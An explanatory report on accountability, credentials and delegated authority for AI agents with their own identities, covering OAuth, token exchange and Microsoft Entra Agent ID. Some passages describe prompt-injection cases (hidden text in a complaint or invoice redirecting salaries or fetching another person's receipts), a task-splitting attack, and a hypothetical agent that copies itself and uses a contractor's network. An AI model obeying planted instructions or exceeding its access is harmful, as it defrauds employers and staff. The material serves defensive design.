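# Accountability and lifecycle management for AI agents acting under their own identities

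## How software gets accounts, credentials and permissions

Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that deals with which people and programs may use an organisation's systems. Many programs that run unattended have their own accounts, just as employees do. Companies are now adding AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that choose and take actions through tools with limited human supervision. An agent with its own account raises questions about who is accountable for it, how much it should be able to access and when its access should end. Organisations have faced the same questions with simpler software for years, and have often left them unanswered.

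An ordinary payroll program shows how software gets accounts, credentials and permissions. Suppose a company of 800 people runs one at two every morning. The program reads the hours worked from a timekeeping database, looks up salaries and bank details in the personnel system, calculates each employee's pay, and writes a payment file to a folder from which the bank collects it.

### An account for the payroll program

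The program needs an account, which is a record that a system uses to recognise someone or something. An account used by a program rather than a person is called a service account. Google Cloud writes in its customer guide that service accounts "represent non-human users" and intends them for software that must reach data or act without an end user. On Google's platform, service accounts have no passwords and cannot sign in through a browser. They are one kind of non-human identity, a category that also includes applications, running workloads (programs or services in operation) and AI agents.

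When the payroll program connects to the timekeeping database, the database checks which account is connecting (authentication) and what that account may do (authorization). The program would pass the first check and fail the second if it proved its identity but then tried to change the hours instead of reading them. A concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), adds identification, which means telling one identity from another, and treats the three as the foundation of the field.

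Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) defines a permission as the ability of an identity to perform an action on a resource. The payroll program needs to read two databases and write to one folder, and under the rule of least privilege it should get only those permissions. But it is more convenient to give it broader ones. Some Google Cloud services create a default service account, which may receive a role that can read and change everything in the project unless the customer has turned that setting off. If an engineer sets up the payroll machine without naming an account, the program can end up running under the default one. Nobody notices the extra permissions because the program runs just as well with them.

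Terms in this field vary in meaning between documents, and NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity warns that many of its terms lack a single, consistent definition. For example, Google's guide uses "principal" for any identity that can receive access, including a service account. In discussions of delegation and responsibility, however, an agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

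### Passwords, keys, tokens and certificates

A program authenticates by presenting a credential, which is something used to prove its identity or its rights. The common kinds of credential differ mainly in how long they last and what a thief can do with a copy.

A program cannot remember a password as a person can, so someone has to store the password where the program can read it, and anybody else who can read that file then has it too. A static key, which is a long secret that a computer generates for software to use, has the same weakness, and it typically works until somebody replaces or cancels it. The engineer who built the payroll program might have downloaded one, pasted it into a settings file and left it there. Google Cloud now advises customers to avoid service account keys whenever possible. If the program runs on Google's own machines, the company can attach the service account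 to the machine, and no key has to be stored in a file. If it runs elsewhere, Google can often accept proof of identity from another provider that the company already uses.

An access token is a credential that gives its holder specific permissions, usually for a limited time. Google's access tokens are bearer tokens, so any program that obtains one can use it as the payroll program could. Expiry limits how long a stolen token works but doesn't prevent theft.

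A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority that the system trusts, that ties a name to a public key. The program proves that it holds the matching private key without ever sending that key, so a copy of the certificate alone is useless. Some systems, such as SPIFFE, a framework for giving running workloads cryptographic identities, automatically issue short-lived certificates. In SPIFFE, an issuing service first checks properties of the process requesting the certificate. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that such a certificate can prove that the system is communicating with a trusted process, but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. This hardly matters for a payroll program, because its code determines what it does.

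### Letting one application use another

So far the program has used only the company's own systems. Now the payroll manager wants it to put pay dates in her online calendar, which another firm runs. The crude solution is to give the program her calendar password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with this. The program has to store the password, probably in readable form, and anyone who breaks into the program gets it. The program can also reach everything she has in the calendar service for as long as the password works. She can end that access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application she gave it to.

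OAuth is the common standard for avoiding this. It separates four roles: the owner of the data (the manager), the application that requests access (the payroll program, which OAuth calls the client), the server that holds the data, and an authorization server that issues tokens. The exchange usually runs as follows.

1. The payroll program sends the manager's browser to the authorization server, along with its own identifier and a list of what it wants to do.
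2. She signs in there, so the program never sees her password, and approves or refuses.
3. If she approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the program with a short-lived code. The code works once, and the standard recommends a life of at most ten minutes.
4. The program proves its own identity to the authorization server and swaps the code for an access token.
5. The program presents the token to the calendar server, which checks it and adds the pay dates.

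The list in the first step consists of scopes. A scope is a short text label for a kind of access, and each service defines its own. One calendar scope might allow a program to add events, and another to read all of them. The authorization server can grant less than the program requested, but must then inform the program which scopes it granted. A user can therefore limit an application only as finely as the service's scopes allow. If the calendar firm offers a single scope that covers everything, the manager must either grant the program full access or not use it.

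In the standard's sample response, the access token lasts one hour. It would expire before a nightly program's second run, so the authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens without asking the manager again. Her one approval can therefore give the program access for years.

A program can also use OAuth when no user is involved. It presents its own credentials and gets a token for resources that it controls or that somebody arranged for it to access beforehand. The server then treats the payroll program as acting on its own behalf, whereas with the calendar the program was acting under the manager's approval.

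### Joiners, movers and leavers

Companies have a reasonably good method for keeping employees' access in order, called the joiner, mover and leaver process. As Google Cloud describes it, the company creates an account for a new employee, changes it when the employee moves to another department, and suspends or deletes it when the employee leaves. Changes in personnel records trigger these steps, and software can carry the changes to other systems. Booth and colleagues list a standard for this, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), which automates creating, updating and removing identities. The process misses things, but it relies on records that people have strong reasons to keep accurate, since a company that forgets to record a departure keeps paying the person who left.

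A payroll program is not hired, and it has no line manager, notice period or personnel record to update. Google says service accounts "aren't associated with any particular employee".

In the program's second year, the engineer who built it moves to another department. The company adjusts her access that week but leaves the service account unchanged. In the third year, a colleague needs salary data for a management report and runs the reporting tool under the payroll account because it can already read that data. The engineer leaves the company in the fifth year, and it closes her user account on her last day. Two years later, the company buys payroll from an outside supplier and stops the nightly run.

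A new administrator then finds a service account with a cryptic name and an empty description. The logs show that it was active last night, but not that the reporting tool was using it, because Google's audit logs record the name of the service account and not the program behind it. The administrator leaves the account on, because switching it off might break something important and leaving it on causes no visible problems.

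Google's guide covers most of this. It recommends creating a separate account for each application, including the application's name in the account name, and listing a contact person in the description field. It also recommends managing the account together with the machine or application it belongs to, so that both are retired at the same time. It advises disabling accounts that look unused before deleting them, because a disabled account can be restored with its permissions intact, while a new account with the same name starts with none. This advice would have helped the administrator a lot. But someone types the contact person's name in by hand, so unless the company links that field to its personnel records, it will still name the engineer long after she has left.

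Accounts often seem to outlast the people who set them up. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* (Cabra, 2025) reports that 7.5% of the machine identities in cloud systems were between five and ten years old, while median employee tenure was 3.9 years. Cabra is director of product marketing at Entro Security, which sells protection for non-human identities and AI agents, and the data come from its customers. The comparison is loose, since an old account can have a suitable new owner, but the person who created a seven-year-old account has probably changed jobs.

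### How many non-human identities there are

Published counts consistently show that these identities outnumber people, but the ratios vary widely. Microsoft's 2023 figure was 10 workload identities per human identity, double its 2021 figure. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) put the ratio at 144 to 1 for the first half of 2025, up from 92 to 1 a year earlier.

Growth explains only a little of the gap. Microsoft observed a doubling in two years, and at that pace 10 to 1 in 2023 would have become about 20 to 1 by 2025. The rest must come largely from what each company counted, and where. Microsoft drew on more than 500 risk assessments of the three big cloud platforms (Amazon's, Google's and its own), and counted virtual machines, apps, services, containers and scripts as workload identities. Entro analysed 27 million identities across its customers' systems. Cabra's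 summary mentions cloud roles and tokens among them but gives no rule for what makes one identity. The rule can change the total a great deal, because the payroll program could count as one identity or as four (a machine, a script, a service account and a key). The number of people depends just as much on who is counted, because a company may have thousands of employees but only a few dozen who ever sign in to its cloud platform.

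Both companies also had something to sell. Microsoft's report ends with an offer to try its permissions-management product. Entro's customers chose to buy protection for non-human identities, which a company with few such identities would have little reason to do. Cabra argues that less careful companies probably have an even larger share of over-powerful accounts. That may be true, but studying these customers more likely raises the ratio itself than lowers it.

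Entro's figures also imply an odd fall of about 8% in the number of people in its data. Cabra reports that non-human identities rose 44% over the year, while their ratio to people rose 56%, from 92 to 144. Entro's customers may have cut staff, but it seems more likely that the set of customers changed, in which case part of the rise in the ratio reflects who was in the sample.

The SC Media article *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* repeats the number without these qualifications, and Otsuka and colleagues cite it for "enterprise environments" in general. The two counts support only the claim that non-human identities outnumbered human ones at least tenfold in the systems these vendors examined, and that the imbalance was growing. Neither count gives a ratio for a typical company.

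### AI agents enter the system

AI agents get their access in two ways. Personal agents mostly get it the way the payroll manager's calendar connection was set up. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents within ChatGPT. Each has its own cloud computer and works across the apps that the user chooses to connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Dots can reach more than 4,000 apps. When a Dot has no assigned task and is looking for ways to help, its connections are read-only. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

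Business products increasingly give the agent its own account instead. At the September launch, OpenAI also previewed specialist agents, which an employer sets up with their own identity and credentials for one defined job. The jobs OpenAI tested internally included invoice processing, which is similar to payroll.

Microsoft is doing this on the largest scale so far. Microsoft (2026) reports that Agent 365, its product for managing agents, has had more than 50 million registrations since May 2026, and lists "who owns each agent" among the questions that arise at this scale. The figure is the seller's own count of register entries and doesn't show how many of the agents do any work. Agents that customers connect from other suppliers, including Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, now automatically receive an identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, with the rollout due to finish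 in December. *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that every new agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, also gets one and that customers cannot opt out. Software therefore now creates these records by default, without anyone deciding that a particular agent should have one, although a record is only part of what makes an identity the agent's own.

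In April, Otsuka and colleagues cited figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. When several programs share a key, an administrator who sees it in a log cannot tell which of them used it.

Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to the nightly payroll run. The engineer could have listed everything the payroll program needed before its first run. Booth and colleagues ask how to do that for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An agent that handles pay complaints may need one employee's timesheets today and the bank's portal tomorrow, and whoever sets up its account has to decide beforehand whether to give it access to both.

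## What it means for an AI agent to have its own identity

An AI agent has its own identity when its organisation has given it a record and credentials that belong to no user. Suppose the company with the payroll program adopts an agent for pay complaints, which reads an employee's message, checks the timesheets and proposes a correction. The company could avoid setting up an identity for the agent by letting it sign in as the payroll manager, or by running it under the service account that the nightly payroll program already uses.

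Running the agent under the manager's identity is quick because she already has the access it needs. But only her identity is then visible to other systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body), warns that logs often make an agent's actions look exactly like the user's. The controls on her account are also designed for a person. Microsoft advises against giving agents ordinary user accounts because agents fail checks such as multifactor authentication and their traffic makes detection software tuned to human sign-ins less effective. The joiner, mover and leaver process might also remove access that an agent should have kept.

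A shared service account distinguishes an agent from staff but not from other software using the account. If a nightly program and a reporting tool also use it, the log lists all three under one name, and suspending the account stops all three.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, conclude that an agent should impersonate neither a user nor a conventional service, and that it should act only when a user has delegated authority to it. Microsoft's looser design lets an agent run scheduled jobs with no user present, under permissions that an administrator approves for the agent itself. The pay agent would need such permissions if it looked for errors overnight. A company therefore has to decide separately whether to give an agent an identity and whether to let it act on its own authority.

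### Four things that "identity" can refer to

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of identity, and warn that mixing them up leads people to apply the wrong remedy.

The trained model is the lowest level. It consists of the weights (the numbers learned in training), the architecture that uses them, and the training history. Either a model card or a hash of the weights can represent it. A model card is a document describing the training data, intended uses and test results, and a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. This identity lasts until somebody retrains the model. The pay agent shares it with every other agent built on the same weights. A model card offers no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

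The configured agent is the model plus the standing instructions (the system prompt), persona, tools and assigned credentials that make it a particular agent. An agent card (a published description of the agent and its skills) or a hash of the system prompt can represent it. Otsuka and colleagues give this level a lifetime of one session or task. That seems too short for many business agents, since the pay agent could keep the same instructions for months. Most identity weaknesses arise at this level because an attacker can insert instructions or steal credentials without altering the model.

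The running workload is one process on one machine, identified by a short-lived certificate or signed token of the kind SPIFFE issues.

Finally, a delegated grant is the authority that a person or organisation has passed to the agent. An OAuth access token or a signed token with a separate field for the acting agent can represent the grant, which lasts as long as its terms allow. Otsuka and colleagues don't treat it as a type equal to the others, because models, agents and workloads can all carry one.

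An account in the company's directory best corresponds to the configured agent, but the account can stay the same while nearly everything else about the agent changes.

### Upgrades, copies, lost memory and stolen keys

The four levels come apart in five situations that a company running agents will probably meet.

| What happens | Trained model | Configured agent | Running workload | Delegated grant | What an auditor needs most |
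|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model under the old name | New | Same settings | New if the process restarts | Same until it ends | The model version at the time |
| New instructions or tools | Same | New | Often the same | Same, perhaps wrongly | The configuration at the time |
| A thousand simultaneous copies | Same | Same | A thousand different ones | Shared or separate | The workload that acted |
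| Erased memory | Same | Same settings, lost state | Same or restarted | Same | The configured agent, with logs from outside its memory |
| A stolen key | Same | Same | The thief's is different | Possibly usable by the thief | The workload that presented the key |

Researchers disagree about whether an upgraded agent is still the same agent. One framework that Otsuka and colleagues describe puts a hash of the model into the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) instead defines the persistent agent at time *t* as a triple of its installed identity (I), its memory (M), and its "body" (B) of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the surrounding software and the machine can all be replaced without making it a different agent. A pure migration must leave the versions of I and B unchanged.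 M may grow, but it must continue from its earlier contents.

Zhao and Zhao tested this on Enoch, a system they built. An established agent kept its identity, memory, code version and old task numbers through a change of machine, a change of chat service, and a joint switch of model and surrounding software from Codex to Claude. In a supervised study, five tasks moved from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. All five succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison tasks that stayed on one system. These small tests show that records can survive a change of model, but Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaves the same way afterwards. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) addresses that separate question with a benchmark that varies the model, holds the rest of the agent fixed, and checks whether the agent still fits its declared identity.

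When a company changes an agent's model, it makes sense to keep the same account and record the change. Creating a new account for every upgrade would force administrators to grant the permissions again and would split the agent's history between accounts. Without a record of the upgrade, an auditor might blame the old model for the new one's mistakes. A company that rents its model over the internet doesn't have the weights, so it can't compute a hash of them and depends on the supplier's version name.

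New instructions or tools can matter more than a new model, and they are easier to miss. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. The operator of an outside tool can also change what the tool does, which widens the agent's reach without any change to the company's own code. A hash of the system prompt would not reveal that change. The paper therefore recommends that new tools and changed tool descriptions trigger a fresh approval or new limits.

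When an AI agent copies itself, it can be unclear how many agents there are. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home user whose agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and brings in several cheaper agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection, and the cheaper agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original and its copies were one agent or eighteen, and answer with two notions of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human, so the number of agents hardly matters. "Thick" identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can direct penalties at the right one. Under thick identity, the original and its copies should count as one agent if they all share the same goals.

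No existing credential shows what an agent's goals are, but a company's auditor can usually manage without thick identity. The auditor may still need to tell copies of an agent apart, for example if one copy out of a thousand has read a malicious email. Microsoft advises customers to run all replicas of an agent under one identity, saying that separate ones add overhead "without any audit, access control, or accountability benefit", but that claim is too strong in such a case. Workload certificates can distinguish the copies without a thousand directory accounts, provided the company keeps logs that link each action to the process behind it.

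Erasing the pay agent's memory leaves its permissions intact. It may have no memory of promising an employee a correction on Monday, but it can still change her pay on Tuesday. Zhao and Zhao regard memory as part of the agent, so a silent reset breaks its continuity. Microsoft regards memory as a data store that the agent's identity has permission to read. Microsoft's view is more useful for access control, while Zhao and Zhao's is more useful for somebody who relied on the promise. Either way, the company should keep its evidence outside the agent's memory. Zhao and Zhao treat a transcript as raw evidence and memory as the selected facts that the agent carries forward.

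Someone who steals an agent's key can impersonate the agent, but the agent itself doesn't change. An auditor then needs to know which process presented the key and from where, and the company needs to replace the key while keeping the agent's account. As with certificates, some newer tokens can't be used without a private key, because the agent must sign the details of each request. A thief who also steals the private key can still use them.

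### Persistent and short-lived identities

Companies also have to choose how long an agent's identity should last. The case for a persistent identity is that it gives the agent a track record, connects it to somebody who must answer for it, and gives administrators something specific to switch off. Microsoft compares it to the identification number that a manufacturer puts on every car. Microsoft sells the system that issues these identities, but the argument holds regardless. In the story by Arbel and colleagues, the investigators struggle partly because some of the agents disappeared without leaving anything to examine.

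However, a track record is less informative for an agent than for an employee. Two years of good decisions under one account are weak evidence about a model installed last week. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes tests of whether an agent keeps its internal state across interactions and whether its attributes and goals stay stable when disturbed. A company could run these tests after an upgrade before relying on the old record.

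Short-lived identities are useful because they leave no standing access for an attacker to steal or an administrator to forget. In one pattern Microsoft describes, a coordinating agent creates a temporary identity for a single interaction, gives it permissions from a template, and deletes it when the session ends. An attacker who breaks in can then do damage only until the task ends, and no old account remains that people are afraid to switch off.

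Temporary identities cause practical problems. Microsoft warns that creating them while an agent is working causes unpredictable delays, and that one identity per meeting or document is impractical at high volume. It also reports that requests sometimes fail when software creates identity records in quick succession, because the system cannot yet find the record it has just made. Investigators still need logs that outlast the identity.

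As a compromise, Surapani and colleagues favour keeping a stable record of the agent but issuing it only short-lived, narrow authority. The record would list the agent's owner, model, permitted tools, memory stores and the points that require human approval. It would also show whether the agent is registered, active, suspended or retired. A retired agent could no longer act, but its record would remain for auditors.

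The pay agent's record might last for years under this design. When an employee complains, the agent would first prove which workload it is, but that proof would not give it access to pay data. A separate check would then cover who is asking, for what task, and whether the action is within the agent's limits. If the request passes, the agent would receive a token to read that employee's timesheets for, say, ten minutes. Separating the two steps prevents the first credential from giving broad access on its own.

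This is probably the best available design, and it greatly reduces the harm from a copied token. It protects less against someone who takes control of the agent itself, because the agent can keep getting new tokens as long as each request looks proper. Ten minutes is also a long time for software. South describes an advertising agent that could turn one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds, and suggests limiting credentials to a fixed number of operations as well as a fixed time.

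Narrow authority is also hard to specify. Surapani and colleagues point out that there is no widely adopted vocabulary for describing an approved task in a form that other systems can enforce. "Resolve this pay complaint" is clear to a manager, but a database needs a list of records and operations. They base their preference for the compromise on a review of 89 sources, not on an experiment comparing the designs, and they allow that other designs may suit some deployments.

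### How Microsoft Entra Agent ID works

Entra Agent ID, which now gives many business agents their identities, supports both persistent and temporary identities. It has three main parts: a template, an instance for each agent, and an optional account that resembles a person's.

Microsoft calls the template an agent identity blueprint. It holds the settings that agents of one kind share, along with the credentials. In a customer's directory, a blueprint can only create and remove agent identities. When a customer adds a blueprint from another supplier, Entra creates a local record of it, and the blueprint's own actions appear in the logs under that record.

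Each instance of an agent is a separate agent identity. Microsoft gives the example of a "Sales Assistant Agent" that five sales teams deploy: North America, South America, large enterprises, smaller businesses, and startups. The company has one blueprint and five agent identities. Each identity has its own identifier, a display name and, usually, a sponsor (a person or group accountable for it). An administrator can disable one team's agent, or stop all five from authenticating by disabling the blueprint.

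Agent identities have no credentials of their own. To act as the North America agent, for example, the software presents the blueprint's credentials and receives a token in that agent's name. The company therefore has fewer secrets to store and replace, but anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to act as any of the five agents. Microsoft recommends a separate blueprint for each trust boundary, meaning each group of agents whose shared machines, secrets, files and network would probably let one break-in reach them all.

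These identities only partly meet the definition at the start of this section, because each agent has its own record but the credentials belong to the blueprint. A token in the North America agent's name therefore shows only that some process with access to those credentials requested it, not that the North America agent did.

The system also records less about the agent than the hard cases require. Microsoft's list of basic components for an agent identity doesn't include the model version or the instructions, so a company has to keep that history elsewhere. An agent identity is a special form of service principal, Entra's existing type of account for applications. Microsoft's planning guide says that agents get separate log entries, but its list of known questions says that audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. An agent identity appears in those logs as a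 service principal, and an investigator has to look up its identifier to find out that it is an agent.

The third part is the agent's user account. Some systems, such as Exchange mailboxes and Teams channels, accept only users, so an agent identity can be permanently paired with one user account. Microsoft does not allow this account to have a password or a privileged administrator role, and it can authenticate only through its parent agent identity. Otherwise it is much like an employee's account. Microsoft says it can have a mailbox, file storage and a place in the organisation chart, and colleagues can mention it by name in documents. The pay agent could have an address for employee complaints and a human manager in the chart.

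This again puts agents in the address list next to people, which is one of Microsoft's reasons for not using ordinary user accounts. The restrictions deal with the more dangerous problems, since nobody can sign in to the account with a guessed password or make it an administrator, but a colleague could still mistake the agent for a person.

### What a credential cannot verify

Otsuka and colleagues' objection to SPIFFE certificates applies to all these arrangements. Every current mechanism authenticates the container of an agent's identity, such as a token or certificate, but not the model, the instructions or the intention behind the next action. Suppose an employee's complaint contains hidden text telling the pay agent to send next month's salaries to a new bank account. If the agent obeys, an outsider is directing it, but every identity check still passes because its certificate is valid,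 the hash of its model matches and the token is correctly signed.

Attaching rules of behaviour to an agent's identity helps only in part. Otsuka and colleagues describe "agent behavioral contracts", which list what an agent must and must not do and can shut it down when it breaks a rule. These contracts would not catch an agent that obeys every rule while pursuing the wrong goal. Otsuka and colleagues propose treating identity as a running estimate of how well an agent's conduct matches what its operator has declared about it, so that confidence falls as the two diverge. The idea is attractive, but they offer it as a framework for future research, not as a working system.

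The objection is correct, but an agent's identity, like an employee's badge, isn't meant to certify good behaviour. A separate identity lets the company set limits on this agent in particular, notice when its activity changes, and stop it without stopping the payroll run. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should treat the model's choice of action as a request, which something other than the model then approves or refuses. If the pay agent's account cannot change bank details, the hidden instruction fails even if the agent tries to follow it.

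That protection depends on the agent using its own account. If the payroll manager has also let it act under her authority, and she can change bank details, the same instruction may succeed.

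## Delegated authority: how an agent acts for a person

An agent can act for a person through impersonation or delegation. An agent that impersonates someone uses that person's credentials or identity, so other systems see only the person. Under delegation, the person gives the agent part of her authority, but the agent "still has its own identity" (RFC 8693), so other systems can see both of them. That standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out how OAuth tokens can express either one.

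Choosing between impersonation and delegation determines who is visible to other systems, but the company still has to decide how much the agent may do. A company could let the pay agent impersonate the payroll manager for ten minutes, with permission only to read timesheets, while delegation can give an agent far too much authority.

### An expense claim that passes through two agents

Suppose Alice, a sales manager, asks an expenses agent to claim back the cost of a business trip. Her receipts are in a document store, which a second agent searches. Under RFC 8693, the company's authorization server can issue tokens with a subject field (the person the work is for), an actor field (whoever is doing it), an audience (the system that should accept the token) and a scope (what the token permits).

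1. Alice signs in, which produces a token with her as the subject and no actor. An optional field called "may_act" names the expenses agent as a party allowed to act for her.
2. The expenses agent sends the server Alice's token and another that proves its own identity. The server checks both and issues a new token, with Alice as subject and the expenses agent as actor, for use with the receipts agent.
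3. The receipts agent exchanges that token, together with proof of its own identity, for one that the document store accepts. Alice is still the subject. The receipts agent is now the actor, and the expenses agent appears inside the actor field as an earlier actor.
4. The store returns the receipts, and the receipts agent passes them back.
5. The expenses agent exchanges Alice's first token again, this time for one that the claims system accepts, and files the claim.

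| Token | Audience | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actor | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's sign-in | Authorization server | Alice | None | None | Read receipts, file claims |
| First agent to second | Receipts agent | Alice | Expenses agent | None | Read receipts |
| Second agent to store | Document store | Alice | Receipts agent | Expenses agent | Read receipts |
| First agent to claims system | Claims system | Alice | Expenses agent | None | File claims |

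The main fields of the token that reaches the document store would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "document-store",
  "scope": "receipts:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "receipts-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "expenses-agent" }
  }
}
```

If the expenses agent sends only Alice's token in the second step, the result can only be impersonation, because the server has no actor to include in the new token. Even if the agent also sends its own token, the server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both Alice and the agent. A company can therefore follow the standard and still issue tokens that don't show an agent was involved.

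The standard also requires the document store to consider only the main fields and the current actor when deciding on access. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". If the company discovers a flaw in the expenses agent, the store can refuse that agent's direct requests, but it may not refuse a request from the receipts agent just because the expenses agent appears earlier in the chain. To stop those requests too, the company would have to block them one step sooner, at the authorization server, while the expenses agent is still the current actor.

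This restriction is sensible because there is little to support the earlier names in the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate a delegation path over several exchanges. It proposes six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the chain each recipient sees. Until systems adopt something similar, the chain is useful for reconstructing events afterwards but is a weak basis for granting access.

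The exchange also doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. In the standard's delegation example, the server issues a one-hour token when the user's token has only 50 seconds left. Cancelling the old token doesn't automatically cancel the new one. The server must validate both incoming tokens, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. A compromised agent that still holds Alice's token from one claim could try to use it for another purpose until it expires.

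### Combining the user's, the agent's and the task's permissions

An agent acting for someone should be able to do only what the user may do, what the agent itself may do, and what the user granted for this task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define a task grant as part of the user's authority, bounded by the organisation's policy. Ibrahim and Li add that a system should check every action against both the agent's own identity and its delegated authority. In set notation, the effective permissions are

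E = U ∩ A ∩ G

where U is the user's permissions, A is the agent's, and G is the grant for the task. In Alice's case, suppose the sets are:

- U = {read Alice's receipts, file Alice's claims, read Alice's payslips, approve her team's claims}
- A = {read Alice's receipts, read Bob's receipts, file Alice's claims, file Bob's claims, approve her team's claims}
- G = {read Alice's receipts, file Alice's claims, read Alice's payslips}

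The grant includes payslips because the agent asked for them and Alice agreed to everything it requested. Only two permissions are in all three sets, so E = {read Alice's receipts, file Alice's claims}. The agent can't read Bob's receipts because Alice can't. It can't read her payslips because the company never gave it that permission, and it can't approve her team's claims because she didn't grant that for this task.

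An OAuth scope such as "read receipts" expresses the grant, but the document store still has to look up what Alice and the agent may do. Under RFC 8693, a token that covers several scopes and several services effectively allows every scope at every service. If the agent requests permission to read and create at both the document store and the claims system, it gets four combinations of permission and service when it needed only two.

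The rule also applies to each action separately, but a series of permitted actions can have a forbidden result. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites an attack that splits a request into subtasks that each look harmless but together break policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Tallam works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells an AI platform for businesses, but the attack comes from other researchers.

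A more practical objection is that agents sometimes need access that their users lack. The expenses agent might have to check a claim against a list of suspected fraudsters that Alice must not read, and the strict rule would prevent this. The company could reasonably give the agent a separate permission for that lookup and let it return only a yes or no. But the agent would then hold authority that Alice lacks, and somebody may trick it into using that authority for them.

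### Narrowing authority at each step

When one agent passes work to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first had. This is called attenuation. If E₁ is what the expenses agent may do for Alice, then the receipts agent may do

E₂ = E₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ G₂

where A₂ is the receipts agent's own permissions and G₂ is what the expenses agent passed on. Suppose the receipts agent can read or delete anyone's receipts, and the expenses agent passes on only permission to read Alice's. Then E₂ = {read Alice's receipts}. Each further agent adds more sets to the intersection, so the result can shrink or stay the same but never grow.

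RFC 8693 doesn't enforce this. It suggests using scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but leaves the details to each deployment. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes firmer rules for use inside a trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls. When a request enters the domain, a central service swaps the incoming access token for a signed token tied to that one transaction. The new token identifies the user, the workload that requested it and a narrow purpose, and it can also fix the details of the request. In the draft's example, the token fixes an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares and lasts six minutes. A compromised program that later receives the token can't change the number of shares without invalidating the signature.

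The central service must refuse a request if the scope is wider than the original token's or if it can't establish what the original scope was. It may replace a transaction token with a narrower one but not a broader one, although the replacement can expire later than the token it replaces. A thief can reuse a copied token until it expires, unless each program keeps a list of the transactions it has already seen. Tulshibagwale and colleagues concede that this isn't always feasible when many copies of a program share no records.

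Fixing the details in advance works better for a share order than for an agent's work. The expenses agent doesn't know the amount of the claim until somebody has found the receipts. The draft allows a replacement token to contain extra details, so the service could add the amount later. Even so, these tokens probably fit the final, concrete step of a task better than the search before it.

Capability tokens take a less centralised approach. A capability token carries its own permissions, so a system can decide on a request from the token without looking up who holds it. Macaroons are capability tokens that any holder can narrow without contacting a server. The issuer first computes a signature s₀ from a secret key and the token's identifier. To add a restriction c₁, such as "only receipts from 3 to 5 March", the expenses agent computes

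s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

where HMAC is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards to recover s₀. The agent passes on the restriction and s₁ but keeps s₀ to itself. The receipts agent can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove the first because that would require s₀. The document store, which knows the secret key, recomputes the signatures from the beginning and checks every restriction.

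Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that combines macaroons with automatic selection of the permissions a task needs. They note that in such systems the selection may depend on a model, and cryptography only prevents later agents from widening it. If the model picks too broad a scope at the start, the receipts agent will have too much access even though every signature is valid. Checking tokens seems to take little time. Tallam reports that one 2026 design for capability tokens verified a token in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

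### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, where the system also kept its billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, and it used its own authority to do what the user asked.

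Hardy's remedy was capabilities. The user would give the compiler the output file's name together with the right to write to it. The compiler would use that right for the output and its own right only for the statistics. Similarly, the expenses agent should use Alice's delegated token for her receipts and its own credentials only for the fraud check.

Hidden text like that in the pay complaint can make an agent a confused deputy even if its user is honest. Suppose a hotel invoice Alice submits contains an instruction for the expenses agent to collect Bob's receipts too. The agent can reach them if it searches under its own account, but the store refuses if the agent uses a token limited to Alice's receipts. The intersection rule wouldn't prevent the agent from following an instruction to inflate Alice's claim, because that is within its authority.

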